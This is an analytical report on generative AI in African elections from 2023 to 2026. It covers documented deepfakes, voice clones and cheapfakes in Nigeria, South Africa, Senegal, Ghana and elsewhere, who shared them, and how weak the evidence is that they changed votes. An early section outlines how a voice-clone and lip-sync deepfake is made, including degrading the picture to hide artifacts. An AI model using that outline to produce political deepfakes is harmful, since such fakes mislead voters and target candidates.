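# Generative AI in African Elections and the Evidence on Its Real Effects

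## The elections, the technology and how African voters get their news

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. ChatGPT, the text tool that made the technology widely known, came out in November 2022, three months before Nigerians elected a president. As several of Africa's largest democracies voted over the next two years, journalists, officials and researchers warned that cheap AI-made fakes would mislead voters and cast doubt on results. Some did appear. How many there were, who saw them and whether they changed anyone's mind or vote are separate questions, and the evidence is much better on some than on others.

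### The elections of 2023 and 2024

Seven elections matter most to this report. In Nigeria, Bola Tinubu of the governing party beat Atiku Abubakar and Peter Obi in February 2023. Senegal elected the opposition candidate Bassirou Diomaye Faye in March 2024. In May 2024 South Africa's African National Congress lost the parliamentary majority it had held since 1994. Rwandans re-elected Paul Kagame in July 2024 with about 99% of the vote. In November 2024 Mauritians voted out their government, and Namibians elected Netumbo Nandi-Ndaitwah of the ruling party, SWAPO. In Ghana, the former president John Mahama defeated the sitting vice-president, Mahamudu Bawumia, in December 2024.

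Sierra Leone, Zimbabwe, Gabon, Liberia, Madagascar, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Egypt also held national votes in 2023. Comoros, Chad, Algeria, Tunisia, Mozambique and Botswana were among the countries that did so in 2024. Musoni (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for electoral administration and management*, counted over 20 African countries that had voted or were about to vote that year. Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland (2026), in *Les Africains veulent des élections*, put the number for 2024 and 2025 combined at almost 40. Nigeria holds its next general election in early 2027.

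### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and cloned voices

Synthetic media are images, sound or video made or altered with generative AI, whether or not they are meant to deceive. They include, for example, a party's AI animation of its own candidate for an advert. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. It can circulate alone as an audio clip or serve as the soundtrack of a deepfake video. A cheapfake is deceptive media made without generative AI, such as an old video of a riot with a new date in the caption.

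Some cases are hard to classify. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Disinformation wars* describes a video that spread in Senegal after the 2024 vote and supposedly showed President Faye giving a speech. The speaker was Ousmane Sonko, Faye's political ally, and someone had used generative AI to translate his French into English. The false claim about who was speaking did not depend on AI, since a wrong caption would have been enough.

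Counts of AI disinformation depend on how researchers define it. Benabid (2026), in *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa*, treats cheapfakes as a form of "synthetic disinformation", alongside deepfakes and automated text. Under that definition, a genuine video with a misleading caption adds to the AI total. Counting cheapfakes separately avoids this problem and makes it possible to ask how much AI added to what propagandists could already do.

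Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. The intent is often unknown, and in those cases "false content" is the safer term. *Generative AI and its Influence on South Africa's 2024 Elections* (Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen, 2024) cites research in six sub-Saharan countries in which people passed on false stories mainly out of a sense of civic duty, to warn others. The existence of fakes also lets anyone embarrassed by a genuine recording dismiss it as AI-made. This tactic is called the deepfake defence, and researchers call the advantage it brings the liar's dividend.

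One of the best-known South African fakes of 2024 was a video in which the American rapper Eminem appeared to endorse the Economic Freedom Fighters, an opposition party. Such a video takes only a few steps to make. The maker finds real footage of the celebrity, ideally an interview with the face turned to the camera, and cuts out a short stretch of clear speech. A voice-cloning program converts that sample into a numerical description of the voice, which it uses to read any typed script aloud. Ohamadike (2026), in *Africa's dominant news source is underprepared for AI disinformation*, lists the requirements as a few seconds of audio, a subscription to a commercial service such as ElevenLabs and a basic prompt.

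Next, a lip-sync program redraws the mouth and jaw in the footage, frame by frame, to match the new soundtrack. The studio, clothes and gestures are real, which is a large part of why the result can look convincing. The maker may then add a party logo, or reduce the picture quality to hide blurring around the lips. A simpler method is to skip the lip-sync and lay the cloned voice over footage in which the mouth is hard to see. Releasing only the audio is easier still, because there are no lip movements to match. Ohamadike was describing the tools of mid-2026, and the makers of the 2023 and 2024 fakes had earlier voice-cloning tools.

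### Where voters get their news

Most of these fakes started online, and a large share of African voters do not get their news there. The best figures come from Afrobarometer, a non-partisan survey network that interviews people face to face in the language they choose. In *La manière dont les Africains s'informent évolue*, Conroy-Krutz, Amewunou and Amakoh (2026) analysed its 50,961 interviews from 38 countries in 2024 and 2025. They found that 59% of people get news from radio every day or a few times a week, 53% from television, 50% from social media, 38% from other internet sources and 13% from newspapers. These averages weight every country equally, so Mauritius, with little more than a million people, counts as much as Nigeria, with more than 200 million.

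Radio's news audience is slowly shrinking. In the 28 countries that Afrobarometer has surveyed regularly, the share of people who regularly get news from radio fell from 71% to 61% over ten years, while the share who get it from social media rose from 22% to 50%. In the 2021 to 2023 survey round, closer to Nigeria's 2023 vote, 65% of people across 39 countries regularly got news from radio and 47% from digital sources of any type, according to Afrobarometer's *Africa's shifting media landscapes*.

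Social media use for news varies widely between groups. In towns 65% of people regularly get news from social media, against 34% in the countryside, where 60% rely on radio. Among adults aged 18 to 35, 58% regularly get news from social media and 55% from radio, but only 28% of people over 55 regularly get news from social media. The share is 72% among people who never go without basic necessities and 37% among the poorest. A fake posted on Facebook or TikTok therefore reaches young, urban and better-off voters first. Others may still hear it second-hand, through a forwarded WhatsApp voice note or a radio presenter who repeats the claim.

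Internet access differs just as much between the countries that voted. Across 39 countries, 46% of adults never went online and 47% owned a smartphone, according to the 2021 to 2023 interviews used in *Africa's digital divide is closing* (Van Wyk-Khosa, Ndumbu and Krönke, 2025).

| Country | Adults online at least a few times a week, 2021/2023 (van Wyk-Khosa and colleagues) | Adults who get news online at least a few times a week, 2024/2025 (Conroy-Krutz and colleagues) |
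|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 36% | 43% |
| Senegal | 52% | 68% |
| South Africa | 69% | 74% |
| Mauritius | 81% | 88% |
| Namibia | 46% | 52% |
| Ghana | 45% | 51% |
| Rwanda | no survey | no survey |

The two columns come from different questions in different years, so the gap between them doesn't measure growth. Conroy-Krutz and colleagues found that regular use of social media for news rose by 49 points in Senegal over the decade, the most of any of the 28 countries. In Nigeria it rose by only 10 points, from 31%. For South Africa, Van Damme and colleagues cite industry data from January 2024 that put internet users at 74.7% of the population and social media users at 42.8%. The Reuters Institute's *South Africa* (2026) gives internet penetration as 78%.

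Much higher numbers also circulate, but most describe people who are already online. Afrobarometer's *Africains sont plus connectés mais la sécurité numérique reste faible* (2026) reports that 92% of Nigerian and 86% of Senegalese respondents use the internet at least a few times a week, but these figures come from a 2024 phone survey of internet users. The Reuters Institute found that 91% of its Nigerian respondents got news online each week, but its *Country and market data* (2026) warns that its Nigerian, Kenyan and South African samples represent younger English speakers, not the national population. The 43% figure is a much better starting point than 91% for estimating the share of all Nigerian adults an online fake could reach.

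### What people expected before 2024

Alarm about AI in elections grew through 2023. *How AI could sway voters in 2024's big elections* (Fitzwilliam, 2023), published in the magazine of the London think tank Chatham House, reported concerns that voters would never be certain that what they saw and heard in a campaign was real. *GenAI will test major 2024 national elections* (2023), a forecast dated 14 December, predicted that AI-made falsehoods would harm elections and public debate in many countries. It listed Egypt and South Africa among the important votes ahead and warned of a growing risk of protests against results. The worry had some basis, since Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedoms, had already found AI tools being used to manipulate political information in at least 16 countries.

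Africa had an earlier case in Gabon, where the presidential office released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had suffered a stroke, to quell rumours about his health. According to Diálogo Político (2025), doubts about the video's authenticity fuelled unrest, and a group of officers attempted a coup. Nobody has proved that the video was fake. People were reacting to the possibility that it might be, an effect that a count of deepfakes would miss.

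Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) gave the best-known sceptical reply in *Misinformation reloaded?*, which addressed the fears that AI would make falsehoods more numerous, more convincing and more personalised to each voter. They argued that falsehoods were already plentiful and that demand limits their spread, so extra supply would mostly go unread. Better quality would add little because people who spread falsehoods already manage with crude material, and polish can make it look less authentic. AI had also done little to improve the systems that deliver targeted content, and personalised messages persuade few people because most recipients ignore them. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay later applied the same reasoning to elections and advised readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems.

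It was unclear how far this reply applied to African elections, because most research on misinformation and persuasion at the time came from the United States and Europe. The argument about demand is strongest where people can easily check a rumour against a trusted source, which is hard in much of rural Africa, where mobile data is expensive. But low internet use also limits the reach of online fakes. Van Damme and colleagues objected to treating the danger as the same in every country that voted in 2024, and the same objection applies to assuming that the danger was small in all of them.

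Ordinary South Africans shared some of the worry. In a 2023 Ipsos poll cited by Van Damme and colleagues, 77% agreed that AI makes realistic fake news easier to produce, and 52% thought it would make disinformation worse. Van Damme and colleagues treat this awareness as a strong source of resilience, which seems generous because the global averages were almost the same, at 74% and 51%. It may be more telling that 75% of South Africans trusted themselves to tell real news from fake, while 49% trusted the average person to do so.

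By 2026, fears had shifted to "swarms" of AI agents, programs that run many accounts at once, pose as people and adapt to replies. Ohamadike and Benabid both describe the danger, though Benabid concedes that fully autonomous swarms are still unevenly documented.

### Five meanings of "effect"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "effect", which can mean five things that each need a different kind of evidence: that people saw a fake, that they believed it, that it changed how or whether they voted, that it damaged trust in elections, or that it altered the result.

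Exposure is the easiest to study, though still hard to study well. Researchers can use view counts, platform data and surveys that ask people what they have seen. A fact-check archive, the published record of claims that a fact-checking organisation has examined, shows that an item existed and that someone thought it worth checking, but not how many people came across it. View counts include repeat plays and plays by people abroad who cannot vote. WhatsApp gives researchers no public count.

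Randomised experiments provide the strongest evidence on whether fakes change beliefs. Researchers show a fake to randomly chosen participants, then compare their beliefs with those of the other participants. Random selection matters because people who already dislike a candidate are likelier both to see an attack on that candidate and to believe it, so a plain survey can mistake existing dislike for an effect of the fake. Benabid cites an estimate that people recognise high-quality deepfake videos as fake only about 25% of the time. People who fail to spot a fake may still not be persuaded by it. For example, a voter could think the Eminem video is genuine and not care what Eminem thinks. Benabid also cites African practitioners who told United Nations University researchers that disinformation tends to reinforce existing beliefs more than it creates new ones.

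Vote choice and turnout are harder to measure. Ballots are secret, so researchers rely on what people say they did or plan to do, although official records can provide turnout for each polling station. The ideal study would randomly select who receives a false claim before polling day, but few researchers would consider that ethical in a real campaign. They more often send warnings or corrections to some voters and compare them with the rest.

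Repeated national surveys measure trust in elections. Malephane and colleagues found that Africans want elections but doubt that the bodies running them ensure a free and transparent vote. Such surveys can detect a fall in trust, but the national trend can't show whether AI caused it, because late ballot papers, court disputes and memories of past rigging also lower trust. Trust can also fall without anyone believing a fake, if constant warnings lead people to doubt genuine recordings.

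Van Damme and colleagues used three indirect measures to judge whether AI had affected South Africa's election: how much AI-made disinformation they could find, the amount of foreign manipulation, and changes in trust in government and the media. They found few cases of AI-made disinformation. Trust in news was 57% in 2024, down from 61% in 2022 but above the 49% of 2019, which is decent evidence that it did not collapse. But these figures don't measure trust in the vote count, and a search for public examples misses most of what people share in private messages.

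The claim that fakes changed an election's outcome is the largest and has the least direct evidence, because nobody can rerun an election without them. Researchers can, however, compare the winning margin with a plausible number of changed votes. Suppose 10 million people vote, 20% of them see a fake, 10% of those believe it and 5% of the believers switch candidate. That makes 10,000 switched votes. If all of them move from the leader to the runner-up, the gap narrows by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points. The rates are invented, but the calculation shows why a video with a million views can leave a result unchanged, and why vote switching caused by fakes could not have decided an election with a margin like Kagame's. It leaves out effects that don't depend on voters, as in Gabon, where soldiers acted on their doubts about a video.

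## Fabricated videos and images documented in the campaigns

### Burkina Faso's avatars

Like the Gabon episode, one of the earliest confirmed cases of AI-made political video in Africa involved a coup rather than an election. After Captain Ibrahim Traoré seized power in Burkina Faso in September 2022, clips circulated in which people who introduced themselves as Americans and pan-Africanists urged the Burkinabè to back the new junta. Allen and Nehring (2025), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa*, trace the clips to Synthesia, a company whose software generates videos of digital presenters, called avatars, reading a customer's script. The company intends the service for training and marketing films.

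Mispronounced words and visual glitches showed that the clips were fabricated, and the faces matched avatars in Synthesia's catalogue. Okolo (2024), in *African Democracy in the Era of Generative Disinformation*, reports that the news outlet VICE confirmed the clips were made with Synthesia, and that the company would not name the customer it banned. An NGO initially linked the clips to the Russian mercenary group Wagner, but nobody has established a connection. It is unclear where the clips first circulated. Allen and Nehring report that they appeared on Facebook and then spread to WhatsApp, whereas Okolo reports that the people who posted them on Facebook and Twitter had received them on WhatsApp.

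The avatar clips were synthetic media but not deepfakes, because they did not make a known person appear to say something they had not said. Nobody knows how many people watched them. The analytics firm Graphika found that Wolf News, a fake news channel that promoted Chinese interests, used the same tool. None of the Wolf News videos Graphika observed had more than 300 views.

Traoré later became the subject of many more fakes. *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*, a commentary from the Institute for Security Studies, an African think tank, describes hundreds of clips in which pop stars and Donald Trump endorse him or enormous crowds cheer him. Many of the posts that glorify him come from outside Burkina Faso. Some fakes flatter him by giving him a powerful enemy. *Manipulated video falsely links Donald Trump to African military*, by the Nigerian fact-checkers at DUBAWA,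 examines a clip from May 2025 in which Trump complains for a minute and a half that Traoré is uniting Africa.

### Nigeria, 2023

Okolo writes that Nigeria's 2023 presidential election was probably one of the first in Africa to see a deluge of AI-generated content. Most of the items researchers name are fabricated endorsements, many of them for Peter Obi, the Labour Party candidate. Allen and Nehring list fake videos in which Nollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump backed him. Okolo also mentions fabricated endorsements from Hollywood actors and from current and former American presidents during the campaign.

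This is weak evidence that fabricated clips flooded the campaign. Allen and Nehring collected no new data and took their Nigerian account from an article in the magazine *Africa in Fact*, while Okolo relied on news reports and fact-checks. Neither work reports who made the endorsement clips, what language they were in or how many people watched them. *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation* (2026), a Deutsche Welle report by the journalist Abiodun Jamiu carried by allAfrica, claims that deepfakes linking candidates to terrorism filled social media in 2023, but does not describe any of them. Allen and Nehring describe a video in which Atiku Abubakar supposedly plans to rig the vote, while Okolo describes what seems to be the same item as a sound recording.

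The only Nigerian item with figures on its reach, a TikTok video, probably involved no AI. It purported to show Babagana Zulum, the governor of Borno State, buying voter cards from displaced people in camps. A celebrity influencer shared it and demanded that the electoral commission and President Muhammadu Buhari act. The cards were actually vouchers meant to keep displaced people from collecting aid twice. The same footage had apparently circulated with a false claim in July 2022.

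Allen and Nehring quote 300,000 reactions and over 60,000 views for the influencer's post. Both numbers can't be right if they describe the same post, since it would have about five reactions for every view. Allen and Nehring call the video a cheapfake but discuss it under the heading of AI disinformation in Africa, directly after the Obi endorsements, so readers could easily count it as an AI case.

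At least one of the Trump clips about Nigerian politics probably came after the election. *Trump backs South Africa's uMkhonto weSizwe Party?* (Alexander, 2024), a fact-check from March 2024, mentions that the fact-checking organisation Africa Check had recently exposed a fake of Trump talking about Nigeria. The fake used footage from a 2017 NBC News interview and still carried the logo of Parrot AI, a program that imitates celebrity voices. According to Alexander, Trump scolds Nigerians in it for criticising President Tinubu. DUBAWA also describes a Trump fake built on a 2017 interview, but says he praises Obi and attacks Tinubu. Either one of the descriptions is wrong or someone made two versions, which would have required only a new script.

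### South Africa, 2024

South Africa has the best-documented cases, because several organisations examined the same clips. One of the first appeared in August 2023, nine months before the vote, and showed President Cyril Ramaphosa announcing a controversial plan to end the country's energy crisis, in the style of his Covid broadcasts to the nation. Africa Check's *Expectations versus reality* (2024), a review of fakes its staff had examined, judged the clip unconvincing but inflammatory enough to spread widely.

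The most widely shared fake of the campaign supported uMkhonto weSizwe (the MK Party), which former president Jacob Zuma backed after the ANC had forced him from power. The video appears to show Donald Trump greeting all South Africans in stilted English and asking them to vote for the party. It started on TikTok, and copies reached X by 9 March 2024. Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, Zuma's daughter and a prominent influencer who later became a member of parliament, shared it there. According to the Digital Forensic Research Lab's case study *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections*, her post included several laughing emojis, so she probably knew the video was fake. X labelled it "manipulated media".

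According to Alexander, Africa Check found that the sound in the clip did not match Trump's lip movements. The fact-checkers searched online for copies of screenshots from the clip and found the same NBC interview that the Nigerian fake had used. Trump's tie, his flag pin and the flag behind him were identical in the clip and the interview. He does not mention the MK Party in the 13-minute original, and could not have, since the party registered in September 2023. The fact-check is dated 28 March, nearly three weeks after the first copies appeared on X.

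DFRLab reports that Zuma-Sambudla's post received more than 150,000 views, while Allen and Nehring write that tens of thousands of X users viewed three copies of the video. The two counts may cover different posts or dates. If each of the 150,000 views had come from a different South African, the viewers would be about 0.6% of the country's 26 million social media users.

Two other X users responded to the fake video by using Parrot AI to put new words over the same footage. In one reply, Trump warns that the previous video was made with AI and recommends the Inkatha Freedom Party. In the other, he recommends the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF).

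A fake clip of Joe Biden, also in English, instead threatened voters with immediate sanctions against South Africa, backed by the European Union, if the ANC won. The clip began on TikTok in March, according to Okolo, and spread to Facebook, X and WhatsApp. The original was no longer on TikTok when DFRLab published its study, but copies survived elsewhere.

Exposing the video took little expertise because it carried a watermark with Parrot AI's web address. Africa Check's *US president did not warn of sanctions if ruling ANC wins* describes how staff made an identical-looking version by choosing Biden's voice from a menu and typing a script. They didn't have to pay or give an email address, though removing the watermark would have cost money. A reverse image search also found versions in which Biden made different claims, some in other languages. Rall (2024), in *Viral video of President Joe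 Biden threatening sanctions on SA*, was still reporting the debunking on 3 May, less than four weeks before the vote. Nobody has publicly identified who made the original video. Africa Check also found a second Biden fake, in which he laughs along to a controversial EFF song.

The video of Eminem endorsing the EFF appeared in February 2024 on a South African meme account on TikTok, according to Okolo. News Verifier Africa's *Did Rapper Eminem shade Nigeria and endorse South Africa?* quotes part of the script, in which he complains that the ANC has left black South Africans with "No jobs, no roads, no water". An animated EFF flag flutters across the lower half of the picture. Africa Check traced the footage to a 2009 interview in which Eminem never mentions the party. TikTok removed the clip, but another account uploaded it to Instagram as humour, and Instagram attached a false-information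 warning and a link to the fact-check.

Africa Check found the impersonations generally sloppy, with glitchy, nearly motionless figures, robotic speech and poor accents, yet people viewed them hundreds of thousands of times in total. This fits the argument in *Misinformation reloaded?* that better quality adds little to misinformation's impact. The poor quality also makes the view counts harder to interpret, because people who laugh at an obviously fake Trump, or share it with laughing emojis, are not necessarily deceived.

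AI-made still images sometimes misled people unintentionally. DFRLab describes a picture of a pothole-filled road below Cape Town's Table Mountain, which an artist had uploaded on 21 April with the label "Ai Art Photography". By 6 May it was on Facebook without the label, as supposed proof of bad government in the Western Cape. The news agency AFP found the original through a reverse image search. The Referendum Party, which wants a vote on independence for that province, openly used AI imagery in its campaign. One pair of pictures presented voters with a choice between two futures, a ruined Cape Town and a gleaming one with hot-air balloons.

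On 18 May, eleven days before the vote, an influencer who opposed secession posted a more aggressive AI image about land and racial violence. One of the men in it wears a flag on his arm that Allen and Nehring associate with white Afrikaner nationalism. They think the image was meant to inflame racial divisions, and that some viewers may have taken it for a real scene despite its stylised look. They call it a deepfake, but "synthetic image" is more accurate unless it depicts an identifiable person. They give no figure for its reach.

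On 13 June, an X user posted an image of the EFF leader Julius Malema in tears, holding a balloon marked "9%", in reply to a message in which Malema encouraged his supporters. The image is plainly a joke about the party's share of the vote. Allen and Nehring use it to illustrate campaigning by supporters of the Democratic Alliance, then the main opposition party. But it appeared two weeks after polling day, so it can't have influenced the result.

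Fact-checkers also received clips that people wrongly suspected were AI-made. In several videos, Fikile Mbalula, the ANC's secretary general, seemed to call Ramaphosa a liar and an "agent of capital", and a reader asked whether they were deepfakes. Africa Check's *Beware, South Africans, videos of politician Fikile Mbalula* reports that the videos had been edited to remove context. Mbalula was quoting other people while defending Ramaphosa.

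### Who shared the South African fakes

The best evidence on who shared these items comes from a study for the Institute for Security Studies (ISS), with data analysis by the South African firm Murmur Intelligence. It began with Real411, a website where the public can report harmful online content. The site had registered seven pieces of AI content among some 250 complaints. Murmur sorted social media accounts into communities according to how much they interacted around a party or an issue. It then identified which communities had posted or amplified each item and plotted their activity over time. Allen and Nehring report the findings, but their report is not an independent check on the research because Allen has also studied the election for the ISS.

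AI content was scarce, and a few political communities accounted for most of it. MK Party supporters, one of the largest of these communities, were responsible for spreading the Trump video. Most posts about it on X came from this community, and Allen and Nehring suggest that its members were looking for validation of a choice they had already made. EFF supporters tried to benefit from the Eminem clip, but pro-MK accounts shared it too, perhaps because both parties were competing against the ANC.

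Activity around each of the main items peaked and then fell quickly, and much of the material appeared months before election day. The quick decline and the nearly three weeks taken by the Trump fact-check suggest that corrections often arrive after most of the sharing has finished. However, old items can return. The researchers reproduce copies of the Eminem clip from 14 February, 1 March and 12 April.

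Besides ordinary political attacks, the researchers found three uses of AI content. Some items used a celebrity to endorse a party. Others supported a narrative by illustrating a story a group was already telling, such as the one about land. Satirical items ridiculed an opponent. The table applies these categories to the four items Allen and Nehring discuss most fully.

| Item | Dates of posts on X | Use | Who mainly shared it |
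|---|---|---|---|
| Trump backs the MK Party | 9 and 10 March 2024 | Endorsement | MK supporters and prominent influencers |
| Eminem backs the EFF | 14 February, 1 March and 12 April 2024 | Endorsement | EFF and MK supporters |
| Land and racial violence | 18 May 2024 | Narrative support | An influencer opposed to Cape independence |
| Malema in tears | 13 June 2024 | Satire | Democratic Alliance supporters |

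The Biden sanctions clip doesn't fit any of the three uses well and belongs with ordinary political attacks. The categories can also overlap, as with the Eminem endorsement, which is partly a joke. A companion page to the study by Van Damme and colleagues, published by the German Council on Foreign Relations, reports 12 separate AI cases in 261 news articles from the first half of 2024 and describes AI use in the election as mostly humorous or experimental.

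These fakes are unlikely to have converted many voters, because the ISS and Murmur data show that most people who shared the leading clip already supported the party it promoted. But the data on shares and replies leave out people who watched a clip without responding, who are usually a much larger group. The data also can't show whether the Trump video made MK supporters more eager to vote. The list of items depended on user reports because platforms did not routinely label AI content.

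The fakes also circulated in private WhatsApp groups, which the ISS study could not observe well. For *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, Gondwe (2025) collected messages from 47 politically active groups between late February and the end of June 2024. The Trump, Biden and Eminem videos all appeared in several large groups, and Gondwe concludes that deepfakes were a major feature of election disinformation on WhatsApp. Africa Check, by contrast, had the impression that there was little AI content. Both may be right about what they saw, because Gondwe chose politically active groups, found through public invitation links and research assistants' contacts, whose members are unusually likely to receive political clips. The study is good evidence that the three videos entered private groups, but nobody knows how many people watched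 them there.

### Senegal and Namibia

People passed off an AI-translated speech by Ousmane Sonko as President Faye's. Unlike the South African fakes, the video showed a real speech. According to Okolo, the footage came from a press conference in 2021, three years before the election. Fact-checkers exposed the video by identifying the speaker and the original event.

French is Senegal's official language and Wolof the most widely spoken, so an English version was probably more useful to audiences abroad. It also spread after Faye had won. The clip is therefore poor evidence that AI influenced Senegalese voters, although Okolo lists Senegal among the countries with suspected or confirmed cases of AI propaganda that influenced elections or triggered coups. It is better evidence that translation tools can spread a false claim to people who would not recognise the speaker or understand the original.

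The main source on Namibia is *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, a study by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society organisations. Its four case studies are Namibia, Ecuador, Singapore and Germany. Overall, it concludes that the surge of deepfakes many people expected in 2024 did not arrive. People used generative AI mostly for entertainment, satire and saving time, and cheapfakes still dominated in some countries of the Global South.

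It is similarly hard to tell whether some items from other elections were made with AI. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation describes altered images from Zimbabwe's August 2023 election that supported a rumour that the opposition Citizens Coalition for Change was boycotting the vote, but it does not say whether anyone used AI to alter them. Ordinary photo-editing software would have been enough. Without more detail, such images are better treated as false content of unknown origin.

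### New cases in 2025 and 2026

Many of the later fakes targeted women in politics. *The Evolving Role of Deepfakes in Shaping Gendered Disinformation* (Nyamwire and Iyer, 2026) draws on social media monitoring by local organisations in Uganda, Tanzania, Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire, countries that all held elections between October 2025 and January 2026.

In Uganda, a sexual video targeted a young woman seeking a youth seat in parliament. Nyamwire and Iyer describe it as AI-generated, with her face placed on another person's body. Her supporters called it a deepfake, while critics spread the rumour that she had leaked it herself for attention. She had to answer for the video whether or not people believed it. Other posts on X and TikTok used manipulated images to portray a senior woman politician as bedridden, and commenters speculated that she had HIV. She replied from her own account that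 the pictures were not of her. A university student also pleaded guilty to making a TikTok video with a cloned voice of the speaker of parliament.

The clearest video case comes from Tanzania, where President Samia Suluhu Hassan was standing in the October 2025 election. A clip on Facebook and Instagram appeared to show her at the United Nations, praising the Kenyan journalist Larry Madowo and offering him her daughter in marriage. Africa Check found that the footage came from her September 2021 address to the General Assembly and that the audio was AI-generated. The clip almost certainly appeared too late to affect the vote, because Madowo had already reported on the deaths of protesters in Tanzania, which came during protests that started on polling day.

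Nyamwire and Iyer present two other videos alongside it that did not need AI. People posted them as footage of chaos in Tanzania, but one showed a Kenyan tax protest in June 2024 and the other showed Nepal's parliament on fire in September 2025. In Côte d'Ivoire, someone attached invented statements to pictures of a former first lady who was running for president. Most of the attacks described in Cameroon were insults and rumours about women's marriages, clothing and sexual relationships, though AI-generated imagery also appeared in posters and videos.

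Despite the title of their work, Nyamwire and Iyer identify only a few items that were clearly made with AI. They don't give a total, and they acknowledge that without systematic data they can't directly compare attacks on women and men. They have stronger evidence about the purpose of such attacks. They argue that the aim is to push women out of public life, and report that one woman in Cameroon left the race after online bullying. Deepfakes were not the cause in her case, but a fabricated sexual video could have the same effect even if no voter believed it. Studies that measure only voters' beliefs would miss this effect on who is willing to stand.

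A contributor to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian expected parties and others to use AI on a far larger scale in the country's 2026 local elections than in 2024. The fakes that fact-checkers documented in mid-2026 were mostly about migration, a major political issue, rather than which party to vote for.

Africa Check reported in *Four ways disinformation about migration is circulating in South Africa* (June 2026) that AI-made visuals were still less common than the older method of taking real pictures out of context. One AI-made video, sent to its WhatsApp line, appears to show an Ethiopian man telling reporters that he won't leave South Africa, but his speech is unnaturally slow and precise.

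Leaders of anti-migrant groups have also been targets. In *Beware of deepfake*, Africa Check judged that a video on TikTok, Instagram and X was likely a deepfake. In it, Zandile Dabula, the leader of Operation Dudula, says in English that her parents are Zimbabwean. It is less clear whether AI was used in a video from August 2026 in which Azola Mrano, a leader of the March and March movement, seems to punch and slap a foreign shop owner. Tau (2026), in *Altered digitally manipulated video falsely shows South African woman physically assaulting*, found that the authentic recording shows only an argument about business rules. Tau calls the video digitally manipulated, which could mean AI or conventional editing, and is concerned that invented violence could provoke real attacks on foreigners.

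Parties campaigning for Nigeria's general election in early 2027 are using AI to inflate crowds and make their following look larger, Lois Ugbede, an assistant editor at DUBAWA, told Deutsche Welle. This use of AI hardly featured in accounts of the 2023 election. Earlier campaigners exaggerated their support with real photographs. In 2024, for example, Africa Check found posts that passed off a May Day gathering in the Caribbean as an MK Party rally. AI saves the work of finding a suitable photograph, and a newly generated crowd has no original that a reverse image search could find.

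In November 2026, Nigeria's electoral commission published its preliminary register of voters. According to allAfrica, the register reportedly contained many portraits that people believed were AI-generated because of their exaggerated facial features. It also had duplicate names and entries for people who had died since the previous election. Duplicate and outdated entries can occur without AI, and photo filters or poor image processing can distort a genuine face, so the portraits remain suspected cases. If they prove to be synthetic, someone may have used them to register voters who don't exist, which would be attempted fraud rather than persuasion. The commission's chairman, Joash Amupitan, has opened an investigation and announced a unit to detect deepfakes and monitor other AI-related threats.

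## Voice recordings that were forged, disputed or falsely denied

### Why a voice is harder to check than a video

A voice recording has none of the visual clues, such as lip movements and watermarks, that exposed the South African fakes of Trump and Biden. Olga Yurkova, co-founder of the Ukrainian fact-checking organisation StopFake, told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that audio fakes contain fewer contextual clues than deepfake videos. *Testing the fault lines* (Finlay, Makena et al., 2024) sampled false election content from South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal and found deepfake voice recordings "especially difficult to verify".

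Detection software helps less than its percentage scores suggest. Developers train detectors on genuine and synthetic voices to pick up small differences between them, often in faint or high-pitched parts of the sound. Compression by messaging apps removes some of that detail, as does playing a clip on one phone and recording it on another. Developers have also trained and tested their tools mostly on English and a few other widely spoken languages, and they publish little about how well the tools handle Hausa, isiZulu or English with a Ghanaian accent. A high score for such a speaker could mean that the voice is synthetic, or only that the training data included few people who talk that way.

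Audio is also hard to verify because a voice note can pass through dozens of WhatsApp groups before a fact-checker receives it. By then there may be no way to find the original file or the person who first posted it. Forgers often present a clip as a secretly recorded conversation, which excuses muffled sound and explains why no journalist was in the room.

### Forged recordings in Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa

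On 3 December 2024, four days before Ghana's election, a supposedly leaked recording appeared on Facebook and YouTube. In it, a voice like Vice-President Bawumia's calls Ghanaians "gullible and weak-minded". The speaker says most of them have forgotten the lies of 2016, when Bawumia's party won power, and tells supporters to keep promising them "a lot of goodies". PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, also found the clip in a TikTok video dated 4 December.

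Fact-Check Ghana's *Viral audio claiming Bawumia described Ghanaians as gullible AI-generated* (2024) reports that the Ghana Fact-checking Coalition, a group of organisations that pooled their work for the election, examined the clip. Its staff listened to the clip alongside five of Bawumia's speeches from YouTube and noticed unnatural changes in pitch and a more polished accent than his own. The Hiya Deepfake Voice Detector then rated it 80% likely to be a deepfake. The staff concluded it probably came from a voice-cloning program such as Resemble AI.

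The verdict that the clip is a forgery looks right. Few politicians have a more polished accent in private than in public, and PolitiFact separately found that the voice lacked Bawumia's natural timbre. The evidence that AI produced it is weaker, consisting of one score and some impressions of how the voice sounds. GhanaFact, another local organisation, called the audio only "likely to be inauthentic".

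A 27-second clip of his rival, John Mahama, spread on WhatsApp the same day. In it, the speaker says that Ghanaians have short memories and that his team should keep lying to them until the vote. Fact-Check Ghana's *Viral audio alleging Mahama advocated lying to electorates AI-generated* (2024) reports much weaker scores than for the Bawumia clip. Hiya's tool rated the audio 62% inauthentic and indicated that its models were uncertain. Deepware, another detector, flagged it as suspicious at 58%, but that score came from a model apparently named after Avatarify, a program for animating faces, so it may reflect the photograph of Mahama posted with the clip more than the voice.

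As a control, the fact-checkers also tested two genuine interviews with Mahama, which Hiya's tool rated 99% and 77% authentic. If a real interview can score 77%, a score of 62% inauthentic on a short WhatsApp clip is weak evidence, and it did not justify the firm verdict that AI had cloned the voice. The scripts are stronger evidence of forgery. In both clips, which surfaced on 3 December, a candidate boasts that voters forget lies and urges supporters to tell more of them. It is unlikely that two rivals were caught making almost the same blunder on the same day.

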